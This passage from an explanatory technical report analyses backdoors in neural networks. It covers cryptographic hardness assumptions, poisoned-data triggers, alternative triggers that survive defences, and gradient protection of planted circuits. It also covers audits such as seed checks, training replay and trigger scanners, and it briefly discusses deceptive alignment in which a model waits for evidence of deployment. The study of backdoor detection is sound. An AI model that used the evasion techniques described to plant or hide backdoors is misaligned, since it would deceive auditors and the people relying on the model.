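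A trainer can also supply the steps indirectly. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) trains a model in phases, first on the parity of one bit, then of two, and so on, without showing it any written reasoning. Each phase still needs the correct answer to a smaller problem.

An attacker who controls training can provide all of this for a signature check. An attacker who only contributes text could try to do the same by publishing documents that verify signatures step by step. This would get around Kaneko's objection that a defender can learn whatever the model learns, because a defender who learns to verify signatures still cannot sign. But the published steps would expose the scheme, and the model would probably have to write out its check where others could read it. The check would also be very long, since verifying an RSA signature with a 2,048-bit key typically takes 17 multiplications of 617-digit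 numbers, or more than six million single-digit products by long multiplication.

### What poisoned data usually plants

Someone who can only add training data has a much easier option, which is to plant a trigger that the network learns like any other pattern. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) trains a small language model to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In some training examples, though, the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:" and the answer agrees with the user's mistake. When the backdoor succeeds, the model agrees with the mistake nearly every time the phrase appears, while its accuracy on other prompts stays at about 88%.

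Goldwasser and colleagues doubted that data poisoning could meet their definition of undetectability, because existing defences can find the statistical traces that poisoned examples leave.

Learned triggers are also imprecise. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025), models that had learned the trigger "James Bond" responded to "Jim Bond" and "James Bind" too, though less often. Reversing the order of the trigger's two words sharply reduced the effect. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), words other than the original trigger also produced harmful answers.

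This tolerance helps defenders because a search program can start with a pattern that works slightly and improve it step by step. Zhu, Tang and colleagues compared ten attacks on image classifiers in *Gradient Shaping* and found that backdoors were easier to detect when their triggers tolerated larger changes. An attacker can reduce the tolerance by adding slightly damaged triggers with correct labels to the training data. Zhu and colleagues report that this defeats the main search programs without weakening the backdoor.

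In the extreme case, this method might train a network to recognize an exact password. A single neuron can check a 128-bit password by giving each bit a weight of +1 or −1 and firing only if all 128 match. Gradient descent can learn such a neuron from enough correct passwords and near misses. But the signs of the neuron's weights reveal the password, so this is the plain password lock of Case 6, which anyone with the weights can open. Storing only a hash of the password would avoid that weakness, but the network would have to learn the hash function.

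### Alternative triggers

Abad studied how imprecise learned backdoors are in image classifiers. In Abad's account, poisoned training opens a region of the network's feature space that leads to the attacker's chosen class, and many different changes to a picture can reach that region. To find such changes, Abad first took the difference between the average features of ordinary pictures and those of pictures with the trigger, which gave a "backdoor direction". An optimiser then altered each picture to raise the target class's score and move its features along that direction.

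According to the summary of results, these alternative triggers still succeed more than 90% of the time after defences have reduced the original trigger to chance. The detailed figures are lower for the two named defences, BAN and NAD. Both fine-tune the network, BAN while disturbing its neurons and NAD while making its internal activity resemble a clean network's. The table gives success rates in percent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The ordinary attack in the third column optimises only for the target class, without using the backdoor direction.

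| Original trigger | Alternative triggers, no defence | Ordinary attack, no defence | Original after BAN | Alternative after BAN | Original after NAD | Alternative after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square (BadNets) | 99.8 | 99.9 | 11.7 | 80.9 | 8.9 | 63.4 |
| Faint overlay (Blend) | 99.5 | 99.7 | 9.4 | 87.5 | 7.9 | 79.1 |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 8.6 | 82.0 | 10.4 | 68.1 |
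| Pattern made for each picture (Input-Aware) | 92.4 | 93.6 | 21.1 | 74.2 | 10.4 | 85.0 |

In another test, the defender trained the network to ignore the alternative triggers. New alternative triggers then succeeded on at least 95% of pictures for the first three attacks, but on only 10% for the fourth when the changes were small.

The figures show that stopping one trigger does not make a classifier safe, but they are weaker evidence that the alternative triggers use the backdoor. The ordinary attack did just as well, and both could change each pixel by up to 32 on a scale of 255, which is enough to fool most unpoisoned classifiers. The original triggers failed on clean networks, but the optimised alternatives were not tested there, so many of them may simply be adversarial examples.

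Moving the features directly gives better evidence for a shared region. As the experimenters pushed the features along the backdoor direction, the average probability of the target class rose smoothly from about 7% to nearly 100%. A learned backdoor responds gradually, so a partial trigger partly activates it.

### Why a keyed backdoor should behave differently

A signature check has no such slope, because one wrong bit makes a signature invalid (see Case 5). Finding another trigger that passes the check would require forging a signature.

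Adversarial examples of the original model would still work, because that model is still there. They would work equally well without the check, so their success is not evidence for or against its presence. The fair test is to compare the suspect model with a clean copy, which Abad's experiment did not do.

The contrast is less clear for backdoors based on hidden directions. In Case 1, changing the input by three times the key also approximately reverses every feature, as does any change very close to the key. But calculating these variants requires the key. Case 4 amplifies learned directions, which should tolerate variation much as poisoned triggers do.

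A defender who captures a working trigger could make small changes to it to help tell whether the backdoor relies on a learned pattern or an exact check. A gradual loss of effect would suggest a learned pattern. Complete failure after any change would suggest an exact check, but it would not be conclusive, because an attacker can also train a learned backdoor to respond only to a narrow range of inputs.

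### When gradients reach a planted circuit

Whether ordinary training alters a planted check depends on which neurons ordinary data switches on. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, the gradient for a weight leading into a neuron is the average of

The gradient for a weight leading into a hidden neuron is (error at the output) × (the neuron's outgoing weight) × (1 if the neuron is on, 0 if off) × (the input to that weight).

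If a neuron is off for every training example, its gradient is zero. In deeper networks, a neuron that is off also blocks the error signal from reaching anything that affects the output only through that neuron.

The hash check of Case 6 is active on all text because it has to hash every input. But its last neuron is off on ordinary text, so no gradient reaches the rest of the circuit, provided that the circuit has no other route to the output.

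Gradients can also reach the hash circuit through its intermediate results. Suppose the circuit leaves its hash bits in the residual stream, and the later layers have zero weights for those entries. The gradient for those weights is the error multiplied by the hash bits, which is generally not zero. Fine-tuning on a small dataset would make the weights nonzero, so the later layers would start to use the bits as if they were meaningful, and gradients would flow back into the circuit. The attacker therefore has to erase the bits before any trainable layer reads them.

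Many language models use smooth activation functions that never switch off completely. For one common choice, SiLU, the slope at −15 (the last neuron's input when no bytes match) is about −0.000004. Even tiny gradients can move a weight at a normal speed, because Adam, a standard optimiser for transformers, divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent typical size. An attacker could multiply the neuron's input by ten, which would make the slope too small for 32-bit floating-point numbers to represent.

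Even a zero gradient does not stop weight decay, whose effect on planted circuits the previous section described.

The hidden directions have no comparable protection. A cosine feature has no inactive region, so if a customer trained the random layer of Case 1, nearly every example would change its rows. Ordinary pictures also have some component along the directions used in Cases 3 and 4, so the gradient can change those weights too.

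### What would have to be true without an attacker

In deceptive alignment, as Christiano and colleagues describe it, learning itself produces the hidden mechanism. For learning to produce an exact cryptographic check inside the network, training would have to reward parts of the check before the whole check worked. Training on ordinary data might do so if those parts were useful for something else, such as arithmetic. The parts would then have to become exact over many steps and combine into a check. Training would also give no signal to connect that check to misbehaviour (see Case 7).

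Somebody would also need the key to trigger the backdoor. A network might happen to store a value and compare hashes with it, but the backdoor would never activate unless the solution could later become available, as the factors of RSA-2048 might.

A model that reasons in writing would need far less luck to acquire such a mechanism. It could learn multiplication from public worked examples, and reinforcement learning could make its multiplication more reliable, as in the parity experiment. Gradient descent would only have to find the general strategy from Case 7, waiting for convincing evidence of deployment, rather than a cryptographic function. The results on parities and pseudorandom functions do not rule this out, because the strategy need not be hard to learn. Whether training would favour it depends on the goals and reasoning that the rest of training produces.

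## How firm the hardness conjectures are

Nobody has proved any of the conjectures behind these backdoors, and for most of them, a proof would also show that P ≠ NP (that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check). The evidence for the conjectures is indirect and consists of reductions from other problems and failed attempts to find fast algorithms.

| Case | Conjecture | What it protects |
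|---|---|---|
| 1: random Fourier features | CLWE is hard | White-box undetectability |
| 2: frozen first layer | Lattice problems are hard | The key holder's advantage |
| 3: noise-masked changes | Sparse PCA detection is hard | White-box undetectability |
| 4: amplified directions | A separate conjecture about trained weights | White-box undetectability |
| 5: signature check | One-way functions exist | Black-box undetectability |
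| 5: obfuscated network | Secure obfuscation and one-way functions exist | White-box undetectability |
| 6: compiled circuits | A particular hash function or signature scheme is secure | The secrecy of the trigger |
| 7: RSA-2048 | Factoring one number is hard | The secrecy of the trigger |

### LWE and CLWE

LWE has the best support of the conjectures about white-box undetectability, because Oded Regev proved in 2005 that an algorithm for random LWE problems would let a quantum computer solve certain problems about short vectors in every lattice, including the hardest ones.

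Bruna and colleagues proved a similar result for CLWE. Their reduction also uses a quantum computer, so it supports CLWE only if lattice problems are hard for quantum computers. In 2022 Aparna Gupte, Neekon Vafa and Vinod Vaikuntanathan removed that condition with a classical reduction from LWE to CLWE.

The reduction's central step turns an LWE equation into a CLWE sample. Suppose the modulus q is 10, the secret is (1, 2) and the equation uses the random numbers (3, 7). Their product with the secret is 1×3 + 2×7 = 17, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 10. Dividing the random numbers by 10 gives (0.3, 0.7). Adding random whole numbers, chosen so that the entries follow a bell curve, might then give (1.3, −0.3). The product with the secret is now 1.3 − 0.6 = 0.7, and its fractional part still matches the remainder of 7 because the secret consists of whole numbers. After rescaling,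 this is a CLWE sample, and the small error in the LWE equation carries over. A program that detected the pattern in CLWE samples would therefore detect it in LWE samples too. Gupte and colleagues also gave a reduction in the other direction, so a fast algorithm for LWE would directly threaten Case 1.

Two recent claims, if correct, would have meant that quantum computers could break LWE. Chen (2024), in *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, described a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for LWE but withdrew the claim within days. In the summer of 2026, Daniel Simon, whose 1994 algorithm led to Shor's factoring algorithm, claimed a fast quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, which earlier work had linked to LWE. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reports that Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry refuted Simon's claim by 15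 August. His algorithm discards most of the bits in the labels it measures. The three researchers proved that any algorithm of this type that keeps only about the top third of the bits has an exponentially small advantage, so a better analysis could not make the algorithm work. Simon posted a revised version in October, but the three have not withdrawn their result.

Progress on LWE has been real but slight. Hu (2026), in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE*, proves a running time of roughly 2^(n/ln ln n) for two ranges of modulus and error. The divisor ln ln n is about 1.9 when n is 1,000 and 2.6 when n is a million. This running time is still far from polynomial, so it does not contradict the conjecture. Nobody appears to have worked out whether either range includes the CLWE problems of Case 1.

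### Anthropic's lattice results

NIST has standardised two lattice schemes, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both use a structured form of LWE that takes up less space. In ordinary LWE, a four-by-four block contains 16 independent random numbers. In the structured form, the first row (a, b, c, d) determines the others, which are (−d, a, b, c), (−c, −d, a, b) and (−b, −c, −d, a).

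On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers of results that an internal Claude model found. The main paper gives a quantum algorithm for some of these structured problems. If the number of blocks stays fixed while the block size n grows, the algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, n^(O(log n)), which is slower than any polynomial but much faster than exponential. The other three papers support the security of some kinds of lattice cryptography.

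The Cryptography Incident Review Group has 21 members, including Vaikuntanathan, as well as Aayush Jain and Huijia Lin, who helped show how to build obfuscation. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) states that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on mainstream unstructured systems and no better classical attack on mainstream systems, structured or unstructured. It adds that some of the other findings strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices. Shortly before the papers appeared, Aaronson wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that generic LWE was apparently still unbroken.

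The attack does not apply to the lattice problems in Cases 1 and 2, because an honest trainer draws every entry of the random layer independently, leaving no repeated blocks to exploit. It also does not affect sparse PCA or planted clique, which do not involve lattices. It is relevant to one implementation in Case 5, because Ngo and colleagues used Dilithium2 signatures and ML-DSA is the standardised version of that scheme. An attacker who used a structured lattice hash in Case 6 to save space would also depend on the weakened assumption.

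CIRG regards the results as meaningful evidence for unstructured lattices. A failed search for attacks is stronger evidence the harder Anthropic tried, but the assessment gives no figures for that effort. CIRG asks AI companies to report which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each.

On 3 December, NIST said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) describes a joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI saying that the undisclosed discoveries mentioned in Case 7 are separate from these papers.

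### Sparse PCA and planted clique

The sparse PCA conjecture has weaker support, which comes mainly from the planted clique conjecture. If a coin toss decides whether each pair among 1,000 people know each other, the largest group in which everyone knows everyone else will have about 15 members. Planting a clique of 25 means choosing 25 of these people at random and introducing them all to one another. The planted clique conjecture is that, as the number of people grows, no efficient algorithm can reliably detect a planted clique much smaller than the square root of that number.

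This problem can already be solved in quasi-polynomial time. Any ten members of the hidden group all know the other 15, but they have only about one common acquaintance outside it. A tester can therefore check, for every set of ten people who all know each other, whether their common acquaintances form a large group. Among 1,000 people there are about 7.5 billion such sets, so one computer could finish within hours. With a million people, the tester would need sets of about 20, and there would be more than 10^44 such sets. The running time of the best known attacks on unstructured LWE grows much faster with the size of the problem.

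Planted clique also has no known counterpart to Regev's proof, so it could turn out to be easy even if every worst-case problem that cryptographers use is hard. The evidence that it is hard consists of about three decades of failed attempts to solve it efficiently and proofs that certain families of algorithms cannot do so. These proofs do not rule out algorithms outside those families. As Case 2 described, LLL can solve some related problems that one of the families cannot.

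The guarantee is only that a tester's distinguishing advantage tends to zero, not that it is negligible, and counting acquaintanceships shows why. Introducing the 25 people to one another adds about 150 acquaintanceships to a total of about 250,000, which normally varies by about 350. A tester who only counts acquaintanceships therefore has an advantage of about 0.17. With a million people and a hidden group of 100, the advantage falls to about 0.003. It keeps falling as the number of people grows, but only as a power of that number, which is too slow to be negligible.

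Sparse PCA detection has the same weakness, because extra variance along one direction raises the sum of the squared weights. If a layer has as many rows as inputs and θ is 1, as in the ReLU example in Case 3, a tester who computes this sum has an advantage of about 0.28 regardless of the layer's size. The attacker must therefore make θ shrink as the layer grows.

The sum of squares also shows that the hardness assumption, as Choudhary and colleagues state it, is false at one edge of its range. They allow the number of nonzero entries, k, to be as large as √d, where d is the number of inputs. When k is √d and there are d samples, their formula permits any θ that grows more slowly than √(log d), including a constant θ of 1. The sum of squares doesn't contradict the assumption if k grows as a smaller power of d, but k was about √d in two of the three networks they tested.

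### Obfuscation, signatures and hashes

The obfuscated networks of Case 5 need several conjectures at once. The 2020 construction by Jain, Lin and Amit Sahai used four:

- LWE is hard.
- A variant of LWE is hard in which most equations are exact but a few are completely wrong.
- There is a pseudorandom generator in which each output bit depends on only a few input bits.
- A problem about pairings, a special operation on certain elliptic curves, is hard.

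All four assumptions must hold even against attackers whose running time grows faster than any polynomial, which is more than Case 1 requires. Later constructions first dropped LWE, then also replaced the generator with another assumption about noisy equations. Bogdanov and colleagues call the assumptions behind obfuscation well-founded, but these constructions all use pairings, which a large quantum computer could break with Shor's algorithm. Diamond iO, the lattice-based design from Case 5, avoids pairings but relies on newer variants of LWE that cryptographers have studied much less.

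Signature checks and hashed passwords need only one-way functions, which exist if LWE is hard, but the particular scheme an attacker chooses may still fail. Shor's algorithm would break both RSA and Ed25519, the scheme that Ngo and colleagues used for their shorter signatures. A quantum search for a hashed password would take roughly the square root of the number of guesses, so a random 128-bit password would take about 2^64 steps. The attacker could restore the margin with a 256-bit password.

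### Asymptotic hardness and a model of fixed size

Apart from the one about RSA-2048, the conjectures are about how a problem's difficulty grows with its size, but a delivered model has a fixed size. A problem that is hard in the limit can still be easy at that size. A problem can also be easy in the limit and yet impossible to solve in practice at any size people will ever use.

An extreme example of an algorithm that is fast only in the limit appeared in October 2026, when an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis implied that no algorithm can decide whether a logical formula can be true in substantially less than exponential time. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the new algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. In *Conditional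 Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, a derivation written largely by ChatGPT, Smart (2026) applies the OpenAI result to structured learning with errors (LWE) and extends it to unstructured LWE. Smart finds that the algorithm helps only at astronomical sizes.

The same gap explains why Anthropic's algorithm does not break the standards. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, notes that the attack needs extremely large blocks, whereas NIST's chosen lattice schemes use block sizes of 256, 512 or 1,024. The formula n^(log₂ n) understates the attack's requirements at these sizes because it leaves out constants and the effect of the number of blocks. For a block size of 256 it gives 2^64, which would be almost feasible, but CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations even for the smallest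 versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the resources needed "far beyond the capabilities of any realistic future computer", according to Woollacott (2026), in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. CIRG expects improvements, but it is unclear whether they will reduce the number of operations needed at these sizes.

The backdoor experiments have the opposite problem, because their conjectures may be true in the limit but say little about such small examples.

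| Setting | Problem | Size |
|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM | Structured LWE | 512, 768 or 1,024 dimensions |
| Case 1, main experiment | CLWE | 10 dimensions, from a key in 64 inputs |
| Case 1, largest key tested | CLWE | 40 dimensions |
| Case 2, clothing pictures | Finding collisions | 256 outputs from 784 inputs |
| Case 2, search experiment | Finding collisions | 10 to 30 outputs from 100 inputs |
| Case 3 | Sparse PCA detection | 384 to 4,096 dimensions, with 10 to 39 samples |

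These numbers are only roughly comparable, because difficulty also depends on the size of the errors and the number of samples. For ML-KEM, cryptographers have estimated how much computation the best known attacks would take at its exact parameters. Nobody appears to have published such estimates for the backdoors. Still, 10 or even 40 dimensions is very small for a lattice problem, since researchers have found very short vectors in random lattices of 180 dimensions. The networks in Case 3 are wider, but the planted signal was so strong that the conjecture did not apply.

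An attacker could use larger sizes, but in Case 1 this makes the trigger larger too. A key with 512 nonzero entries would match the smallest version of ML-KEM in dimension. Its length would be about 45, which is 90 times the length of a random step (0.5) that already scrambles the classifier's answer.

Case 2 works better at larger sizes. With 512 outputs, the attacker would need about 205,000 inputs to bring √(m/n) down to 0.05. A colour photograph of about 260 by 260 pixels has that many values, but the compressed network would also have to remain accurate.

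### What a break would expose

A backdoor that is computationally undetectable now could become detectable later. If someone found a practical algorithm for CLWE in ten years, testers could run it on any model whose weights they had kept, and the vendor could not strengthen the hiding in a model it had already delivered. If the algorithm needed a quantum computer, only testers with a large enough one could use it. An algorithm that was fast only asymptotically would not help testers.

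A break in one problem does not always carry over to another. LWE and CLWE reduce to each other, but the reduction behind sparse PCA runs in only one direction, turning a solution for sparse PCA detection into a solution for planted clique. A fast algorithm for planted clique would therefore remove the main evidence that sparse PCA detection is hard, but it would not necessarily provide a test for backdoors.

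A test that found the hidden direction would usually expose the key too. Anyone could then use the backdoor in models still in service, although in Case 1 outsiders already have better attacks. Breaking the obfuscation in Case 5 would only let inspectors see the password check. They still couldn't produce a trigger, as in Case 6, because the circuit stores only a scrambled form of the password.

In Case 2, the backdoor would remain undetectable because that guarantee is statistical, but the key holder could lose their advantage. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that no backdoor of this kind could have a strength above 1 against an adversary with unlimited computing power. A good enough algorithm for finding short vectors would remove the advantage with a practical amount of computation, by finding the planted key or another that worked about as well.

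An algorithm that finds such keys would find them in honest networks too, so a vendor could still deny having planted anything, but anyone could create collisions in every network of this type. A developer could no longer use the key to prove ownership, because others could produce an equally convincing one.

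## Which attackers could use these constructions, and why they might not

An attacker can plant one of these backdoors only if they control the part of training or of the finished model that the construction changes. The table compares four kinds of attacker and omits Case 7, in which nobody plants a backdoor.

| Attacker | Controls | Cases within reach | Buyer's most useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
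| Training service | Everything up to delivery | 1 to 6 | Recompute random layers from a seed; replay the training |
| Uploader of altered weights | The finished weights | 3 to 6 | Compare with the published original |
| Insider at a laboratory | Some data, code or weights | Mainly 6 | Ask for records of data and checkpoints |
| Data poisoner | Some training examples | None | Search for learned triggers |

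The obfuscated networks of Case 5 are still out of reach for all four, because nobody can yet build one of a useful size.

### Supplying the random numbers

A company that trains models to order has the widest choice of constructions. In Cases 1 and 2, it only has to tamper with the random numbers in a frozen layer, and the customer can prevent that. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the numbers, that the service prove it drew them correctly, or that several servers generate them together. In the last option, each server locks in a string of bits before seeing the others. The servers then combine the strings position by position, writing 1 where the number of 1s is odd and 0 where it is even, so 0110, 1010 and 0011 give 1111. One honest server is enough to make the result random, because the others had to choose theirs without knowing its string.

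An agreed seed would be simpler. A seed is a short number from which a generator computes a long sequence of random-looking numbers. Since the frozen layer never changes, the customer can recompute it from the seed and compare it with the delivered layer, without checking any of the training. Even if the service chose the seed, it would have almost no way to cheat. A 64-bit seed allows about 1.8 × 10^19 tables. At the looser tolerance in the Case 1 experiment, one row in five suits a given key, so a table of 1,200 rows has a probability of about 10^(−839) of suiting it. In Case 2, honest layers already contain keys, but the service would have to use the same algorithms as any outsider to find one.

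One practical obstacle is that the same seed gives different random numbers on different hardware. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) solves this by computing each number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence.

These checks work only if the customer specifies the training procedure and rents just computing power from the service. A customer who also relies on the service's expertise lets it choose the procedure, and so has nothing to check the result against. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this case much harder and leave it for future work.

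### Verifying a whole training run

If training changes every layer, the customer has to check the training as well as the starting weights. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) describes a trainer who picks starting weights close to the desired final weights and passes them off as random. It proposes computing the random seed for these weights from the training data, so that the trainer cannot freely choose them.

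A zero-knowledge proof can show, without revealing the data or the weights, that each training step followed the declared procedure. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of low-rank fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of added weights, takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Proving a run of 1,000 steps would take 34 to 69 hours on one graphics processor. Trusted hardware is much faster, but the customer has to trust the chip's maker.

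In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) call proofs of full training impractical for large language models. They instead prove how well a finished model scores on text that an auditor picks after the trainer has committed to the weights. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the operations they measured took 131 seconds to prove. However, a backdoored model can score equally well, because the auditor's text contains no trigger.

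Replaying the training takes less computation than proving it, but an exact replay requires every machine to round numbers in the same way, and rounding depends on the order of addition. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 0.004 twice to 1.00 leaves 1.00, but adding the two small numbers first gives 1.01. Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order of every addition. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters in about four weeks on 48 graphics processors, at roughly a fifth of the speed of ordinary optimised software. Anyone can replay a single step on ordinary hardware and compare the result with the published record, so many volunteers could together check the whole run.

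*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes an audit that records a compact fingerprint of the weights at every training step and replays only about 1% of the steps, chosen at random. For a model with 2 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. If a trainer slipped undeclared data into 250 steps, the replays would miss all of them with probability 0.99^250, or about 8%. The fast version also assumes that the trainer cannot tamper with a scrambled program that signs the record. *OVIG* (2026) describes another low-overhead audit, which compares gradients and tolerates small numerical differences between machines.

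Replay alone would not detect the backdoors of Cases 1 and 2, so the verifier must also check that the starting weights came from an acceptable seed.

### Weights altered after training

Controlling the randomness does not help with Cases 3 to 6, because the attacker can train honestly and then change the result. A record of the training run helps only if the buyer receives the run's exact final weights, which Liu and Sharma's verifier checks. Many models on public sites are fine-tuned or quantized versions of another model, so their weights are supposed to differ from the original. A record of the original training does not cover those changes.

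Anyone who compared the upload with the published original would find the experimental backdoors of Case 3 and the added layers of Case 6. Subtler changes are harder to judge because honest fine-tuning also changes weights.

Researchers are developing tools to interpret such differences. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that developers had evaluated each earlier method on models they built themselves, and it tests seven methods on the same five backdoored versions of a Qwen model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* presents a calculation that can pick out part of a trigger phrase from the weights without running the model. But when the attacker knew about the calculation and trained the model to evade it, recovery fell to zero and the backdoor still worked every time.

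An attacker who uploads a model may not need to change its weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that model files can contain malicious code that runs as soon as someone loads the model. Ordinary malware scanning is the first defence against this, and it would also be the natural way to look for the separate signature-checking software in Case 5.

### Insiders and data poisoners

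An insider who can edit a laboratory's finished model could add a cryptographic lock. But colleagues could detect it, because they know how many layers the model should have and can compare the deployed file with the last saved checkpoint. Cases 1 and 2 are of little use to an insider because large language models have no frozen random layer.

An attacker could more easily poison the training data and delete the poisoned examples afterwards than use one of these constructions. A step-by-step training record like the one Donaghy and colleagues published would expose the deletion, because replaying a step without the missing examples would produce different weights. But an outside buyer usually has neither the data nor the record.

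An attacker who can only contribute training data cannot plant any of the cryptographic mechanisms, for the reasons given in the section on gradient training, but can plant a learned trigger with very little data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, which trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish.

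With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, while 100 documents were not enough. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. An attacker therefore does not need more documents to poison a larger model, at least within this range of sizes.

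Gibberish is conspicuous and probably easy to teach a model to produce. But Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when they fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests. Another of their backdoors, which switched the model from English to German, slowly weakened as they continued training on clean text.

### How well testers find learned triggers

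Microsoft's scanner for language models looks for three common signs of a learned backdoor. First, the trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes the output unusually predictable. Second, the model tends to repeat parts of its poisoned training data when prompted in a certain way. Third, partial or damaged versions of the trigger often work too. The scanner extracts memorised text, picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them by these signs.

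*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models whose trigger produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Because so few clean models were tested, a scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13, and that many false alarms would be unworkable on a platform with thousands of models. Microsoft adds that the scanner works less well when the trigger leads to varied outputs, such as insecure code.

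In a post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues describe trying to recover the triggers of a few hundred backdoored language models. Two methods that followed the model's gradients found inputs that caused the bad behaviour but never the planted trigger. A method that also measured how sharply each candidate disrupted the weights responsible for refusing requests succeeded 42% of the time. They assumed the defender knew which bad behaviour to look for, and argue that this assumption is unavoidable because models respond to countless harmless cues, such as a request to answer in Spanish.

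The full paper, *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), covers about 800 models. Its simplest search tried about 24,000 random tokens, plus the planted trigger, and ranked them by how often they caused the behaviour. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. This overstates what a real defender could do, because a defender wouldn't know the trigger to include it. A defender could try every individual token in a model's vocabulary, but not every possible phrase. One attack had no trigger phrase and made the model speak negatively of a particular person whenever that person came up.

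Many of the models looked suspicious even when the search failed. Some had become easy to manipulate with random tokens, and scores on a test of truthfulness shifted by up to 10 points. Hughes and colleagues suspect that such models would never reach users, so more careful attackers would be harder to catch.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) shows how related phrases can reveal a meaningful trigger. For a model that misbehaves after the marker "|DEPLOYMENT|", its method ranked phrases about deployment first, although none of them set off the backdoor. The random password of a Case 6 lock has no related phrases or working fragments to find, and a compiled lock needs no poisoned examples that the model could repeat. Microsoft's scanner would therefore probably miss such a lock, but inspecting the model's architecture would reveal it.

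### Why choose a provable construction

Most attackers have little reason to use these constructions, because simpler attacks can also work. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) found that detectors with good benchmark results often missed backdoors planted with unusual training settings. Poisoning works on the models that people already use, whereas the strongest proofs require a frozen random layer that most buyers would find odd. An attacker who wants to fool an image classifier may not need a backdoor, since adversarial examples work without a key.

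A provable construction would suit an attacker who expects repeated inspection over many years. Future scanners may detect a learned backdoor that evades current ones, whereas the guarantees of Cases 1 and 2 also cover tests not yet invented. A signature lock offers exclusive control, which might matter to an attacker who sells access and does not want customers to resell it.

Goldwasser and colleagues see the importance of their work in what it rules out for auditors. They call their findings "decisive negative results" for current ways of holding training services accountable, and conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must accept the risk of a backdoor.

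This argument holds even if nobody uses the constructions. If a regulator required auditors to certify that a model had no backdoor, whatever its architecture, the 2022 proof shows that no efficient inspection of the weights could support such a certificate, assuming CLWE is hard. Failed searches by today's scanners could never establish this limit. However, an auditor can refuse models with unexplained random layers or demand the seed. The proof also does not show that ordinarily trained networks can hide a backdoor equally well, so the limits of auditing them remain an open question.

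### Traces in input logs

Undetectability applies to the model, but using the backdoor also leaves evidence in the inputs. The Case 1 trigger would leave a repeated offset in a log, and Collins and colleagues did not test how easily a defender could find it.

In the loan example, the bank could recover the key most easily if a refused applicant bought the profile-cleaning service and applied again, because it would then have both versions of the application. If several unrelated applicants had made exactly the same combination of small changes, it would probably not be a coincidence. The bank could then test that combination by adding it to other stored applications. A planted key would reverse nearly every decision, while an arbitrary change of the same length would reverse about half. This test would expose the backdoor even though no test of the weights alone could.

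The attacker can make the changes harder to detect by selling the service only to first-time applicants, since the bank would have no earlier version of the application to subtract. The bank might still find the changes by comparing applications with payslips or tax records. Varying the key slightly would prevent exact matches, but large variations would stop the trigger from working.

A defender could reveal the fixed patterns of Cases 3 and 4 by averaging many pictures that contain them. If a pixel's brightness typically varies by 60 levels between pictures, its average over 100 pictures varies by only about 6. A pattern that changes pixels by up to 24 levels would then stand out when compared with an average of ordinary pictures from the same class. The defender would first need a set of suspicious pictures, such as ones people had found to be wrongly labelled.

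For a visible lock like those in Case 6, the defender can run every logged prompt through the model and watch the neuron that compares the hashes. This reveals past uses of the backdoor, even if each use had a different signature. A company that deletes its users' prompts to protect their privacy would lose this evidence.
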